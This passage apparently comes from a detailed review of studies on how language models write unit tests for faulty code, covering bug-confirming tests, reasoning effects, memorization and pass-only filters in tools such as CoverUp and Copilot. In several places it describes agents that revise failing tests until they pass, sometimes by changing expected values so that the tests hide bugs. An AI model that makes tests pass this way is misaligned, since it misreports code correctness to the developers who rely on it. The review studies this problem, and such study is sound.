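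The shift went in the expected direction for all 33 combinations of scorer and test-writing configuration. This confirms that the effect doesn't depend on one company's model or on chance differences between two runs. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because a model's output comes from these same probabilities, so any change in the tests should show up in them.

### Do stronger models resist the effect?

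Zhao and colleagues concluded that the models most capable of writing correct tests may also be the easiest to mislead with buggy code. When shown buggy code, reasoning models wrote bug-confirming tests 4.61 percent of the time, compared with 2.94 percent for other models. Configurations that produced many bug-confirming tests from buggy code also tended to produce many bug-revealing tests from repaired code, with a linear correlation of 0.90.

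Part of this correlation arises because some models write more tests. Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus wrote 4,857 tests from buggy code and had the most that confirmed bugs, at 239. xAI's Grok-3 wrote 2,543 and had the fewest, at 71. Across the 13 configurations, the total number of tests correlates at about 0.8 with each of the two counts that Zhao and colleagues compared. When they used percentages, which adjust for the number of tests, the correlation was 0.72. This is still substantial, but one percentage accounts for only about half of the variation in the other.

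Even the percentages don't isolate susceptibility to faulty code. A model that chooses unusual inputs will reach more bugs, so it will probably write more bug-confirming tests from buggy code and more bug-revealing tests from repaired code. A fairer comparison uses only the tests that distinguish the two versions. From buggy code, 64 percent of these tests confirmed the bug for reasoning models, compared with 46 percent for the others. The effect of reasoning is clearest in the two models that ran both ways:

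| Tests written from buggy code | Bug-confirming | Bug-revealing | Share that confirm the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 114 | 140 | 45% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning** | 155 | 99 | 61% |
| **Claude 4 Sonnet** | 149 | 88 | 63% |
| **Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning** | 187 | 88 | 68% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote 254 distinguishing tests with reasoning and 254 without, but many more of the tests written with reasoning confirmed the bug. A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps a model work out what the faulty code returns. A model that traces the code less carefully may rely more on the method's name, or arrive at a value that matches neither version. Reasoning models wrote somewhat fewer invalid tests, which fits this explanation.

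This is better evidence about reasoning than about ability in general. Zhao and colleagues used the share of bug-revealing tests written from repaired code as a sign of capability, and reasoning slightly lowered that share for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Huang and colleagues, who tested older models, found no strong relationship between how well a model writes code and how much incorrect code harms its tests.

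Konstantinou and colleagues later repeated their experiment with GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It accepted up to 92 percent of correct assertions when the code was correct, far more than most of the older models did. With faulty code, its acceptance rate fell by 19 to 27 percentage points, a larger drop than for any older model, though it started from a higher rate than most of them. Even then, it accepted a larger share of correct assertions than the three older general-purpose models did with correct code.

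These results show no sign that the effect weakened as models improved through 2025. None of these experiments included a model released in 2026, so they don't show how strongly faulty code affects the newest models.

### Studies with more favorable results

Two studies from 2026 seem to show that models can avoid the problem, but their designs differ in an important way from those of the experiments above.

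In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) used ten bugs from the Commons Lang project. For each bug, they compared the faulty and repaired code and wrote a plain-language requirement describing the correct behavior. Five models then wrote small Java programs to compute the expected results. For four of the models, these results agreed with the requirement more often than they agreed with the project's actual code.

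The models saw only the requirement and basic details such as the method's name and return type, so this doesn't show that they resisted faulty code. DeepSeek-V3's expected results matched the requirement 88.9 percent of the time and the code 85.9 percent of the time, and no model favored the requirement by much more than 3 points. The gaps could hardly have been large, because the requirement and the code agreed on nearly 96 percent of the test cases. The study, which Ma and Eisty describe as a pilot, suggests that models can often derive expected results from a good requirement, but someone who already knew about the bug wrote these requirements.

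*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash with existing tests in several Python projects. The generated tests revealed 20 of 29 real bugs (69 percent), while the human-written tests revealed 5 (17.2 percent).

A search program gave the model access to the answer by adding up to three relevant documents to its prompt, drawn from a collection that included a description of the bug and the exact changes that repaired it. Even so, the model failed to write a bug-revealing test for 9 of the 29 bugs. The human authors had written their tests before the repair or without reference to the bug. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this difference and conclude that generated tests are most useful when a programmer is fixing a bug and wants a test that will catch it if it returns. They expect the advantage to disappear when nobody knows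 about the bug. They also cite Haroon and colleagues, who found that generated tests become worse at detecting faults as code changes.

Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, give a more relevant counterexample, because their models did see buggy code. They took 36 recent Java bugs, each with a developer's test that exposed it. They removed the assertions from the tests and asked GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder, a model trained on code, to write new ones, without mentioning a bug in the prompt.

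Between 40 and 54 percent of the attempts produced a bug-revealing test, depending on how much code the model saw. Most of the other attempts produced tests that did not compile or that failed on both the buggy and the fixed code. The published rates imply that at most about 6 percent of the attempts produced a test that passed on the buggy code, so bug-confirming tests must have been rare.

The developer's test probably made the task much easier. One of the bugs was in jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages. A method was supposed to make an independent copy of a list of permitted page elements, but later changes to the original also affected the copy. The developer's test creates a list, copies it and then changes the original. A programmer reading this could guess that the copy should stay the same. A comment above the faulty method also says it makes a "deep copy", meaning an independent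 one. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the model had to think of such a test itself.

Faulty code may still have misled the models in Bodicoat and colleagues' study. When a model saw only the developer's test, about 83 percent of the attempts that compiled revealed the bug, compared with about 68 percent when it also saw the buggy method. More attempts compiled when the model saw the method, so the two percentages cover different sets of attempts, and part of the drop may have another cause. Showing the model the entire class raised the share of all attempts that revealed the bug to 54 percent, mainly because many more attempts compiled.

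### Could the models have memorized the repairs?

Defects4J has been public since 2014, and the projects it draws on have published their repaired code and tests. Public code used to train a model may therefore include the correct version of a buggy method that researchers later give it. A model that memorized the repair could write a test that reveals the bug without working out what the method should do.

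Such memorization would probably make buggy code look less harmful than it is, because it would help the model assert the right result despite the buggy code. It could also widen the gap between buggy and repaired code if the repaired method helped the model reproduce the project's own tests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the risk but doubt that it explains their results, because the models wrote better tests when a description replaced the code, and rewording a problem normally makes memorized answers harder to retrieve. This argument is weak, because the prompt still contained the method's signature and other code from the same class, which could also have helped the model retrieve the repair.

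Other experiments provide better evidence. Konstantinou and colleagues created new faults for their main experiment, so the models could have memorized the original code but not the faulty versions. The models were still less likely to accept correct assertions when the code was faulty. Huang and colleagues used incorrect programs written by models and found a similar effect on generated tests. Bodicoat and colleagues tested two models on bugs that became public after the models were trained. The best combination of model and prompt revealed the bug in 74 percent of attempts, so a model can infer intended behavior without having seen the repair.

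Memorization is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that faulty code misleads models, and it may hide part of the problem. A company's private code has no public repairs for a model to remember, and Zhao and colleagues note that models may also lack the specialized knowledge needed to infer what such code should do. Bug-confirming tests could be more common for private code than the 3.84 percent measured on public Java projects.

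## Experiments on code and tests written by the same model

When a developer asks an assistant for a function and then for its tests, the model has written any bug in the function, and whatever caused the bug may also affect the tests. Konstantinou and colleagues studied this situation in *On the risk of coding before testing*. The 14 and 25 percent detection rates used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule come from that paper.

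### How the experiment worked

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The tasks came from three collections of Python problems. HumanEval+ has the 164 problems of HumanEval with many more tests, MBPP has 974 introductory problems, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 harder tasks that often require external libraries. Each task comes with a description, a reference solution, and tests.

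For every task, each model wrote ten solutions from the description. The researchers ran the solutions against the collection's own tests and kept the programs that ran without crashing but gave at least one wrong answer. They discarded any program that failed more than half of the tests, because almost any test would have caught it. If several faulty programs remained for a task, the researchers kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

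The models then wrote tests for these programs under different conditions. In the description-only condition, the model saw the task description in a new session, without any code. The same-conversation condition recreated an ordinary exchange with an assistant, with a history containing the request for the function, the faulty program as the model's reply, and a request for unit tests. In two further conditions, the model saw the faulty code in a new session, either with the description or alone.

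The model could revise tests that did not compile, but the researchers neither asked it to change failing tests nor deleted them, so the experiment had no pass-only filter. A fault counted as detected if at least one test was bug-revealing.

### Detection with and without the code

Tests from the description-only condition detected about 25 percent of the faults, compared with about 14 percent for tests requested in the same conversation as the code. The table shows how many percentage points detection fell below the description-only rate when the model could see the code. The last three columns are for special prompts discussed below.

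| | Description and code | Same conversation | Summary first | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 15.2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 18.2 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 10.7 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
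| **Average** | 13.2 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 |

The paper writes these gaps with percent signs, but they must be percentage points, because relative percentages would not add up the way these do. Adding the code to the description lowered detection by 13.2 on average, and then removing the description lowered it by another 1.9, for a total of 15.1. The relative loss is much larger. A fall from 25 to 14 percent, for example, means that the tests detect 44 percent fewer faults. The paper also gives slightly lower averages for two of the columns, 11.7 for the same conversation and 13.4 for step-by-step reasoning, which don't match its figures for the individual models. Both sets of averages support the same conclusions.

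Removing the description led to a loss of only 1.9 points, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models. The small loss is surprising because, of the two sources, only the description contains the right answer. When the models could see the code, they apparently took most of their expected results from it, even when the same prompt included a correct description of the task.

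How the code reached the model also made little difference. For each model, the loss when the code was pasted into a new session was within three points of the loss when it appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. This suggests that the harm comes mainly from having faulty code in the context, rather than from a model's bias toward its own code. The experiment can't confirm this because no model was asked to test another model's code.

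The experiment compared tests written with and without access to the code, although the paper's title suggests a comparison of tests written earlier and later. The description-only tests would have been the same whether or not the program already existed. A developer who has already generated the code could therefore get the same benefit by generating tests in a new session from only the original request. Writing the tests first also ensures that the code isn't available, though it has other effects too.

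### Asking the model to reason or check its work

Konstantinou and colleagues tried three prompting techniques that earlier work had used to improve generated code or tests. In the first, the model summarized the code in plain language before writing tests. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, it reasoned step by step about the expected behavior and the cases worth testing. In *chain-of-verification* prompting, it wrote the tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them.

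None of these closed the gap. The largest improvement for any model, compared with giving it only the description and the code, was 1.5 points, from chain-of-verification. Summarizing made detection worse for all five models, by 2.1 to 2.5 points. A likely reason is that an accurate summary of faulty code presents the fault as a requirement. For example, a summary of the faulty leap-year function would include the rule that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, and a model writing tests from that summary would expect `True` for 1900.

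Research on mathematical and logical problems may help explain why self-checking has so little effect. In *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 11 models solved problems either from scratch or after reading one or two incorrect solutions, which they were told to verify first. Reading the incorrect solutions typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect.

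One task was the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Each answer can be drawn as a tree of operations, so the researchers could count the changes needed to turn one answer into another. Answers written after reading an incorrect solution were closer to that solution than answers written from scratch. A model can therefore recognize that an attempt is wrong and still follow much of its reasoning. Similarly, a model that suspects a bug in a function may still use the function's logic to work out what a test should expect.

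### Why the tests missed faults

Tests can miss a fault because they never use an input that makes the faulty program go wrong, or because they use such an input but don't assert the right result. To separate these cases, Konstantinou and colleagues measured how often tests *triggered* a fault, meaning that the faulty program and the reference solution gave different outputs for a test's input, regardless of the test's assertion. In the leap-year example, any test that runs the function on 1900 triggers the fault, but it detects the fault only if it asserts that the result is `False`.

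More thorough tests should be more numerous, cover more code or trigger more faults. The description-only tests were not more numerous. The five models together wrote 11,957 tests from descriptions alone and 12,899 in the same-conversation condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults.

Line coverage was above 95 percent for every model in both main conditions, and the two conditions never differed by more than 1.6 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3, coverage was slightly higher in the conversation condition, where detection was lower.

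Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults of any condition, yet they detected the most. A model given the code probably chooses inputs that suit the code's branches and boundaries, which makes its tests more likely to trigger the fault, but it then takes the wrong expected value from the same code. When a test written from the description alone does trigger a fault, its expected value is more often correct.

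Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that the difference probably comes from the quality of the assertions, but note that they did not measure this directly. A test that triggers a fault without detecting it could be bug-confirming, but it could also be invalid because it expects a value that neither the correct nor the faulty code returns, or non-distinguishing because its assertion is too loose, such as a check that the result is either `True` or `False`. The study doesn't report how common each case was, so the rate of bug-confirming tests can't be calculated from the 14 percent rate.

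*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), a second analysis of the 318 Java methods described in the previous section, also found that coverage is a poor guide to bug detection when the code may be faulty. It compared coverage with the detection of real bugs across more than 100,000 tests. Average branch coverage had a correlation of 0.86 with bug detection across the 13 configurations when the models had seen repaired code, but every measure of coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection when they had seen buggy code.

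### Vaguer descriptions

Developers' requests are rarely as precise as the task descriptions in these collections. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore repeated the description-only condition on the MBPP problems with three kinds of weakened description from earlier research. One kind left out information, one used vaguer words, and one changed the syntax and formatting.

Tests written from these weakened descriptions still detected more faults than tests written from the code and the original description together. The advantage was 14.0 points for descriptions with missing information, 11.6 for vague wording and 10.6 for changed formatting. For some models, the weakened descriptions worked slightly better than the originals, though not consistently.

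This result is encouraging for developers who can write only a rough description, but it may be too favorable. MBPP has been public since 2021, so a model may have been trained on its problems and need only a few words to reproduce the missing details. The faulty programs were also generated from the original descriptions, and only the tests from incomplete ones. In practice, a model would write both the program and the tests from the same vague request, which makes a shared misreading more likely. The paper raises this danger in its conclusion, but the experiment didn't test for it.

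### How far the rates apply

The gap could be smaller than 11 points with ordinary mistakes instead of deliberately hard faults, because a program that fails most tests would probably fail some generated test in any condition. Hard faults still matter in practice because they are the most likely to go unnoticed in a quick trial of the program.

The tasks are also small and self-contained, and their descriptions specify the whole function. In a large project, the intended behavior may depend on other parts of the system that the description doesn't mention. A model that can't see the code might then write tests that don't run, or that expect reasonable but incorrect behavior. The benefit of hiding the code would depend on how much of the missing information someone could add to the description.

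Another limitation is that the researchers inserted the faulty reply into the conversation, so the model had not produced it in that session. This let them test the same fault in every condition, and the code was the kind a model writes. Real coding agents also run programs, read error messages and revise their work before anyone asks for tests, and any of these steps could strengthen or weaken the code's influence on the tests.

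All five models were small or mid-sized, and the companies behind them offer stronger ones. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, incorrect solutions did the least harm to the strongest models. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, a single incorrect solution lowered GPT-5's score by at most about 6 points and that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro by at most about 4, whereas GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9 to 17.5 percent on one set. If the same holds for tests, seeing faulty code would harm the largest current models less. The Java experiments suggest otherwise, since reasoning made models more likely to assert the faulty result, but those models had no written description to check the code against, so the two findings don't directly conflict. Among the five models here, the two that used reasoning, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, lost about as much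 as the others.

### Harder faults and lower detection rates

A larger study from September 2026 found that generated tests often reach the faults in model-written code but almost never detect them. The study, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026), examined whether choosing tests for high coverage, or for their ability to catch injected faults, helps find models' mistakes. It used the same five models and three collections as the first paper, plus a small fourth collection, NaturalCodeBench. Konstantinou and Papadakis worked on both papers, so the second isn't a fully independent check of the first.

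The models wrote 233,300 programs, half from the original descriptions and half from versions with deliberate defects such as missing or ambiguous information. To find faulty programs, the researchers added generated tests to the collections' own, designed to make a program behave differently from the reference solution. They compared each program's output directly with the reference solution's, so a wrong assertion in a generated test didn't matter.

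This procedure identified 73,785 faulty programs. Many of the faults were obvious, and about 16 percent of them caused a difference on more than 99 percent of the tests. The researchers discarded the 43,272 easiest and kept only the hardest remaining fault for each model and task, which left 6,066.

A model then wrote a pool of tests for each task. From this pool, the researchers drew tests at random and kept each one that increased the chosen measure, until the selection scored as high as the whole pool. They did this 100 times per fault for each of three measures, with these average results:

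| Measure used to select tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement coverage** | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| **Branch coverage** | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| **Injected faults caught** | 32.2% | 1.8% |

The choice of measure made little difference, and selecting tests at random worked nearly as well. Much more importantly, the tests detected only about one in twenty of the faults they triggered, whichever measure was used. A developer looking only at the test inputs would have judged these tests far more useful than they were.

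Several design differences could explain why these rates are much lower than the 14 percent in the earlier study. The faults were harder to detect, since each affected at most a quarter of the tests instead of half. The researchers measured small selections of tests rather than all the tests a model wrote. Some programs were also written from defective descriptions, and a program that differs from the reference solution can still be a reasonable answer to an ambiguous request.

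The test-generation tool may also have contributed. Both studies used LLM-Plain, a simple program that asks a model for tests and returns any errors for correction. The earlier study limited these corrections to compilation errors so that failing tests would survive. Hamidi and colleagues ran the tool in its default configuration. If this also led the model to revise tests because they failed, it would have removed some tests that revealed faults. Their paper doesn't examine this possibility.

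### Expected values from the written specification

Hamidi and colleagues also tried to correct the assertions. They took tests that triggered a fault, removed the expected results, and asked a model to supply new ones from the written task description without seeing the program. The setup gave the model two advantages that a developer wouldn't have, because the researchers already knew that a fault existed and had found inputs that exposed it.

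For tests selected by their ability to catch injected faults, the new assertions raised detection from 1.8 to roughly 8.5 percent. The best result was for GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, where detection rose from 1.0 to 28.6 percent. Detection fell in one of the 20 combinations of model and collection, from 2.7 percent to zero.

The new assertions did not change the detection rates of tests selected by statement or branch coverage. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the unchanged inputs, but that explains only why coverage stayed the same. Detection depends on the assertions, so better ones should have helped these tests too. The corrected tests may have joined the original pool and seldom been selected because they added no coverage. If so, the unchanged rates reflect how the researchers selected tests and don't show that correct expected values are useless. The 6.6-point gain could also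 understate or overstate the benefit for a complete set of tests.

### Why tests written without the code still miss most faults

Even in the first experiment's better condition, where the models had no code to copy from, the tests missed about three quarters of the faults. The earlier function that closes accounts on day 31 instead of day 30 illustrates the possible causes. Tests that use only day 5 and day 90 miss the fault because their inputs are poorly chosen. A test that checks day 30 and expects the account to be open contains the same misreading as the code. A test that checks day 30 but gets the calendar arithmetic wrong has an unrelated error, and will probably fail on the correct program too.

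The following table uses figures from Hamidi and colleagues to estimate roughly what happened to every 100 hard faults with the tests selected for catching injected faults. The estimate assumes that the new assertions did not affect how many faults the tests triggered, since the inputs were the same.

| Outcome per 100 faults | Original assertions | Assertions from the description |
|---|---|---|
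| **Not triggered** | 68 | 68 |
| **Triggered but not detected** | 30 | 24 |
| **Detected** | 2 | 8 |

In this setting, tests miss more faults because of poor inputs than because of wrong expected values. The same may be true of the description-only tests in the first experiment, which often triggered the fewest faults. But the exact proportions don't carry over, because the September study used harder faults and smaller selections of tests.

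Not all 24 faults in the middle row are shared misreadings, because models also make unrelated slips. According to *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025), when models tested their own programs on HumanEval and MBPP, the tests failed correct programs more often than faulty ones. This may be partly because most programs for these easy problems are correct, so there are more of them to fail by mistake. Still, each time a test failed a correct program, the test contained a mistake that the code did not share. An assistant that treats such a test as correct may break working code to make the test pass, a risk that *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) also describes.

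However, some shared misreadings probably appear in the table as poor inputs. A model that omits the century rule from a leap-year function may also leave 1900 out of the tests. No assertion is wrong in that case, but the tests have the same gap as the code, and better inputs from another source would expose it.

There is indirect evidence that such gaps are common. In the voting study by Nogueira and colleagues, programs failed on the same tests even more consistently when the inputs were unusual, such as the largest value a problem allows. The difference between programs from one model and programs from different models also roughly doubled on these inputs. The researchers inspected about 650 partly correct programs and found that failures that looked different often had the same cause. On one problem about how values are connected on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns,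 but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities such as the size of the grid. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that models' coding errors cluster tightly while people's are widely spread, and that generated tests tend to focus on the kinds of errors models make.

Researchers could measure part of this directly by counting the bug-confirming tests that a model writes without seeing the code. The model can't have copied the faulty result from the code, so apart from coincidences, such a test must reflect the same misunderstanding that caused the bug. The Java experiment found such tests for an average of 29 methods, but human programmers had written the bugs in those methods. The number could well be higher for a model's own mistakes, but neither of the two studies of model-written code reports it.

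## Simulated project histories: what happens when only passing tests are kept

The experiments on model-written code kept failing tests so that researchers could count the ones that revealed a fault. Many test-generation tools repair or discard failing tests, so only passing tests become part of the project.

### How a pass-only filter works

A typical tool follows these steps:

1. The model writes a test, usually aimed at lines of code that no existing test executes.
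2. The tool runs the test on the current code.
3. If the test fails, the tool either discards it or sends the error message to the model and asks for a revision.
4. If the test passes and increases coverage, the tool keeps it.

Keeping only passing tests works well when the code is correct, because a test with a wrong expected value fails and the tool removes it. If the code is faulty, bug-revealing and invalid tests fail, so every remaining test is either bug-confirming or non-distinguishing. Only an experiment can show how many of each remain.

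Many tools have the model revise its tests because this produces many more usable ones. *CoverUp* (2024), which describes a test generator of the same name, attributes nearly 40 percent of the tool's successful tests to continuing the dialogue with the model after a test fails to run, fails an assertion or adds no coverage.

Toolmakers filter out failing tests because models write so many of them. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, ran five tools on 393 classes from six Java projects. On average, nearly 20 percent of the generated tests did not compile and almost 43 percent did not pass. LLM-Plain, the simple tool from the experiments on model-written code, covered about 50 percent of the lines, compared with 39 percent for CoverUp. Newer models therefore seem to need less elaborate prompting,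 but even LLM-Plain had the models revise tests that failed.

Konstantinou and colleagues also removed all failing tests before calculating coverage and the share of injected faults caught, as these measures require. A tool evaluated this way gets no credit for a test that fails because of a real bug, while a bug-confirming test raises the tool's score.

### Three tools on students' programs

*Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) tested three tools on 287 faulty Python programs. Students at the National University of Singapore had written the programs for four introductory assignments. Each assignment had a reference solution.

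GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, at that time wrote tests without running them. CoverAgent, from the company CodiumAI, discarded failing tests and told the model not to write similar ones. CoverUp sent failures back to the model for revision. Each tool started without any existing tests, and the final sets of tests had these results:

| | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|
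| **Passed on the faulty program only** | 12 (4%) | 171 (60%) | 62 (22%) |
| **Passed on both programs** | 15 (5%) | 116 (40%) | 29 (10%) |
| **Passed on the reference solution only** | 194 (68%) | 0 | 0 |
| **Failed on both programs** | 66 (23%) | 0 | 0 |
| **No tests kept** | 0 | 0 | 196 (68%) |

CoverUp kept no tests for 196 programs because its repairs failed. Of the 91 programs for which it kept tests, 68 percent had a test set that passed only on the faulty program.

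Mathews and Nagappan sometimes call these results test cases, but each column adds up to 287, so each result must describe the whole set of tests for one program. A single wrong assertion makes a whole set fail on the reference solution. The 60 and 68 percent figures therefore probably overstate the share of individual tests that confirmed a bug.

CoverAgent discarded 470 tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution, and CoverUp discarded 400. For these simple exercises, the model often wrote tests that caught the bug, and the filter removed them. Copilot's results support this explanation, because 68 percent of its unfiltered test sets failed on the faulty program and passed in full on the reference solution. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since the tools also differed in their prompts and possibly their models.

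A tool can confirm a bug even without a filter that keeps only passing tests. Mathews and Nagappan gave Copilot a function called `find_sum` that mistakenly added 1 to the sum of two numbers. Copilot wrote five assertions, and every expected value was 1 too high, such as 4 for the sum of 1 and 2. The function's name was the main clue to what it should do, but Copilot's assertions matched the code instead.

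Mathews and Nagappan also tried the two filtering tools on a few real bugs. One was in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, which had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1 from January 2016 to May 2019. Both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1. The remaining tests didn't assert the wrong code, but they didn't show that the tools had encountered a problem with that digit either.

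Another bug, in the web framework Django, made a function crash when it received dates with time zones. The tools reached their coverage targets and stopped before testing different time zones, so they never exposed the bug and the filter had no failing test to remove.

### How these tools have changed

Copilot's good result in 2024 depended on not running the tests, but at least one version now runs them. Microsoft (2026) describes a testing feature for C# that generates tests, runs them, tries to fix any failures and repeats this until the developer has "a stable starting point". Microsoft's training page *Extend tests with ghost text and fix failing tests* includes a sample request for Copilot's agent to apply fixes and rerun the tests until they pass, after which the developer reviews the changes.

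In this process, the agent fixes a bug if it corrects the function but hides the bug if it changes the test's expected value. Microsoft's documentation also describes the assertions as predictable and type-safe because the tool relies on the C# compiler. A compiler can check that an expected value is a number, but not that it is the correct number.

CoverUp still adds only tests that pass on their own and increase coverage, according to instructions from the PLASMA lab, which developed the tool. On CoverUp's download page, Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger describe the tests as based on the user's code and therefore useful for regression testing. This description is accurate, but a user who wants to find bugs could easily miss its significance.

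Qodo, which was called CodiumAI until 2024, advertised its test generator as "beginning with regression tests". Breuss writes in *Qodo* that the company now concentrates instead on reviewing *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that other programmers can examine before the project adopts them. The 2024 results therefore show what a pass-only filter does to generated tests, but they don't measure how current versions of these products perform.

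### Faults in changes to three Python projects

The student programs were short and had no later history. To study what happens to generated tests in a large, changing project, Charoosaei and colleagues used 145 merged pull requests from three open-source Python projects. Fifty came from SciPy, a library for scientific computing, 50 from Qiskit, IBM's software for quantum computing, and 45 from pandas, a library for data analysis.

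The researchers treated the code after each merged change as correct and injected 60,780 faults into it, one at a time, in or near the functions that the change had modified. They discarded every fault that the project's own tests detected, because a developer would probably have noticed it before merging. For each remaining fault, they gave a language model both the correct and the faulty function and up to eight attempts to write a test that distinguished them. If every attempt failed, they dropped the fault, since the altered code might have behaved exactly like the original. This left 17,538 faults.

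Claude Haiku 4.5 then played the part of a developer's test-writing assistant. It saw the code before the change, the faulty code after it and the differences between them, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to write a test that passed on the faulty code and executed the changed lines. A normal tool would have discarded any test that still failed at that point. Charoosaei and colleagues kept these tests so that they could see what a tool would have lost, and obtained a test for 16,416 of the faults:

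| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bug-confirming** | 587 (16.9%) | 281 (8.4%) | 1,614 (16.9%) |
| **Bug-revealing** | 90 (2.6%) | 81 (2.4%) | 455 (4.8%) |
| **Non-distinguishing** | 2,251 (64.6%) | 2,333 (69.5%) | 3,961 (41.4%) |
| **Invalid** | 555 (15.9%) | 660 (19.7%) | 3,548 (37.0%) |

Bug-confirming tests were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as bug-revealing ones. The exact rates are uncertain because they varied widely between pull requests. SciPy's rate of 16.9 percent, for example, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.4 to 26.2 percent. But in all three projects, the entire interval for bug-confirming tests was above the interval for bug-revealing tests.

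The percentages in the table include failing tests that a real tool would have discarded. Without them, bug-confirming tests would have made up 21 percent of the remaining tests in SciPy, 11 percent in Qiskit and 29 percent in pandas. These shares are well above the roughly 6 percent implied by Zhao and colleagues' experiment on real Java bugs. One likely reason is that Claude Haiku 4.5 aimed its tests at the changed lines and revised them until they passed, though the faults, model and programming language also differed.

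SciPy pull request 20284 gives an example of a bug-confirming test. The code checks whether an optimizer (a routine that searches for the best value of a function) is missing. The injected fault reversed this check, so calling the code with its default settings raised an error. The generated test asserts that this call should raise an error, so it passes on the faulty code and fails once someone corrects the check.

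Between 37 and 57 percent of the bug-confirming tests expected an error like this, compared with 3 to 9 percent of the bug-revealing ones. The revision process may help explain the difference, because a model that writes an ordinary test and sees the code raise an error can make the test pass by expecting that error. Even when Charoosaei and colleagues excluded all tests that expected an error, bug-confirming tests were still 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as bug-revealing ones.

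Another possible explanation was that the model expected the code to behave as it had before the pull request, and some injected faults happened to restore that behavior. The researchers checked this by running the bug-confirming tests on the earlier code. In 99.8 percent of the cases they could compare, the behavior the test recorded had not existed before the pull request.

At least one injected fault led to a bug-confirming test in 92 of the 145 pull requests, or 63 percent. This figure probably overstates the risk in a real change, which is likely to contain far fewer mistakes than the researchers injected. They obtained an average of 113 tests per pull request, each for a different fault. For a single fault of the kind they studied, the chance of a bug-confirming test was about 8 to 17 percent.

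### Following the tests through later changes

A project might correct these tests by accident as it evolves. Another part of the program could begin to depend on the right behavior, or a new feature could make the fault visible. Charoosaei and colleagues checked for this by carrying each bug-confirming test forward through the project's real history. After every later pull request in their sample, they injected the same fault into the updated code and ran the test with and without the fault. They stopped following a test if someone had rewritten or removed the code that contained the fault.

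| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bug-confirming tests followed** | 587 | 279 | 1,614 |
| **Still confirmed the fault at the end** | 85.5% | 82.8% | 90.9% |
| **Code containing the fault was rewritten** | 14.3% | 17.2% | 8.7% |
| **A developer's test detected the fault at some point** | 36.3% | 6.1% | 7.6% |

The last row overlaps with the others, because the researchers continued to follow a generated test after a developer's test had detected the fault.

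Half of the tests in SciPy had a history of at least four months, in Qiskit six and in pandas nine, and the longest history was 14 months. Only seven of the 2,480 tests ever began to detect their fault. All seven were in pandas, and they detected it because the code crashed, not because an assertion became correct. Five of these faults had replaced a name in the list of required packages with an empty string. A later change made the program try to load every package on the list, so it crashed at the empty name.

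These high survival rates depend mostly on how often developers rewrote the relevant code, because a test normally gives the same result until the code it runs changes. If nobody touches the faulty leap-year function for a year, a test that expects `True` for 1900 will pass for a year. In the cases where the researchers could still inject the fault, at least 99.5 percent of the tests continued to confirm it.

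This is good evidence that ordinary changes elsewhere in a project rarely correct a bug-confirming test. It doesn't show how long a real bug would go unnoticed, because the simulation didn't include users reporting wrong results or programmers looking at the tests. The researchers also stopped following a test when the faulty code was rewritten, which is when the test could start to cause trouble. If the new code is correct, the old test will probably fail, and the programmer may conclude that the rewrite broke something.

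The detection rates for developers' own tests are also difficult to apply to real projects. All the faults had escaped the project's tests at first, so any detection had to come from later changes to the tests or the code. But the developers were working on the correct code, since the faults existed only in the simulation. If the bugs had been real, the developers might have found them sooner, or written tests that accepted them too. SciPy's much higher rate at least shows that a project's testing habits can make a large difference.

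### Many faults at once

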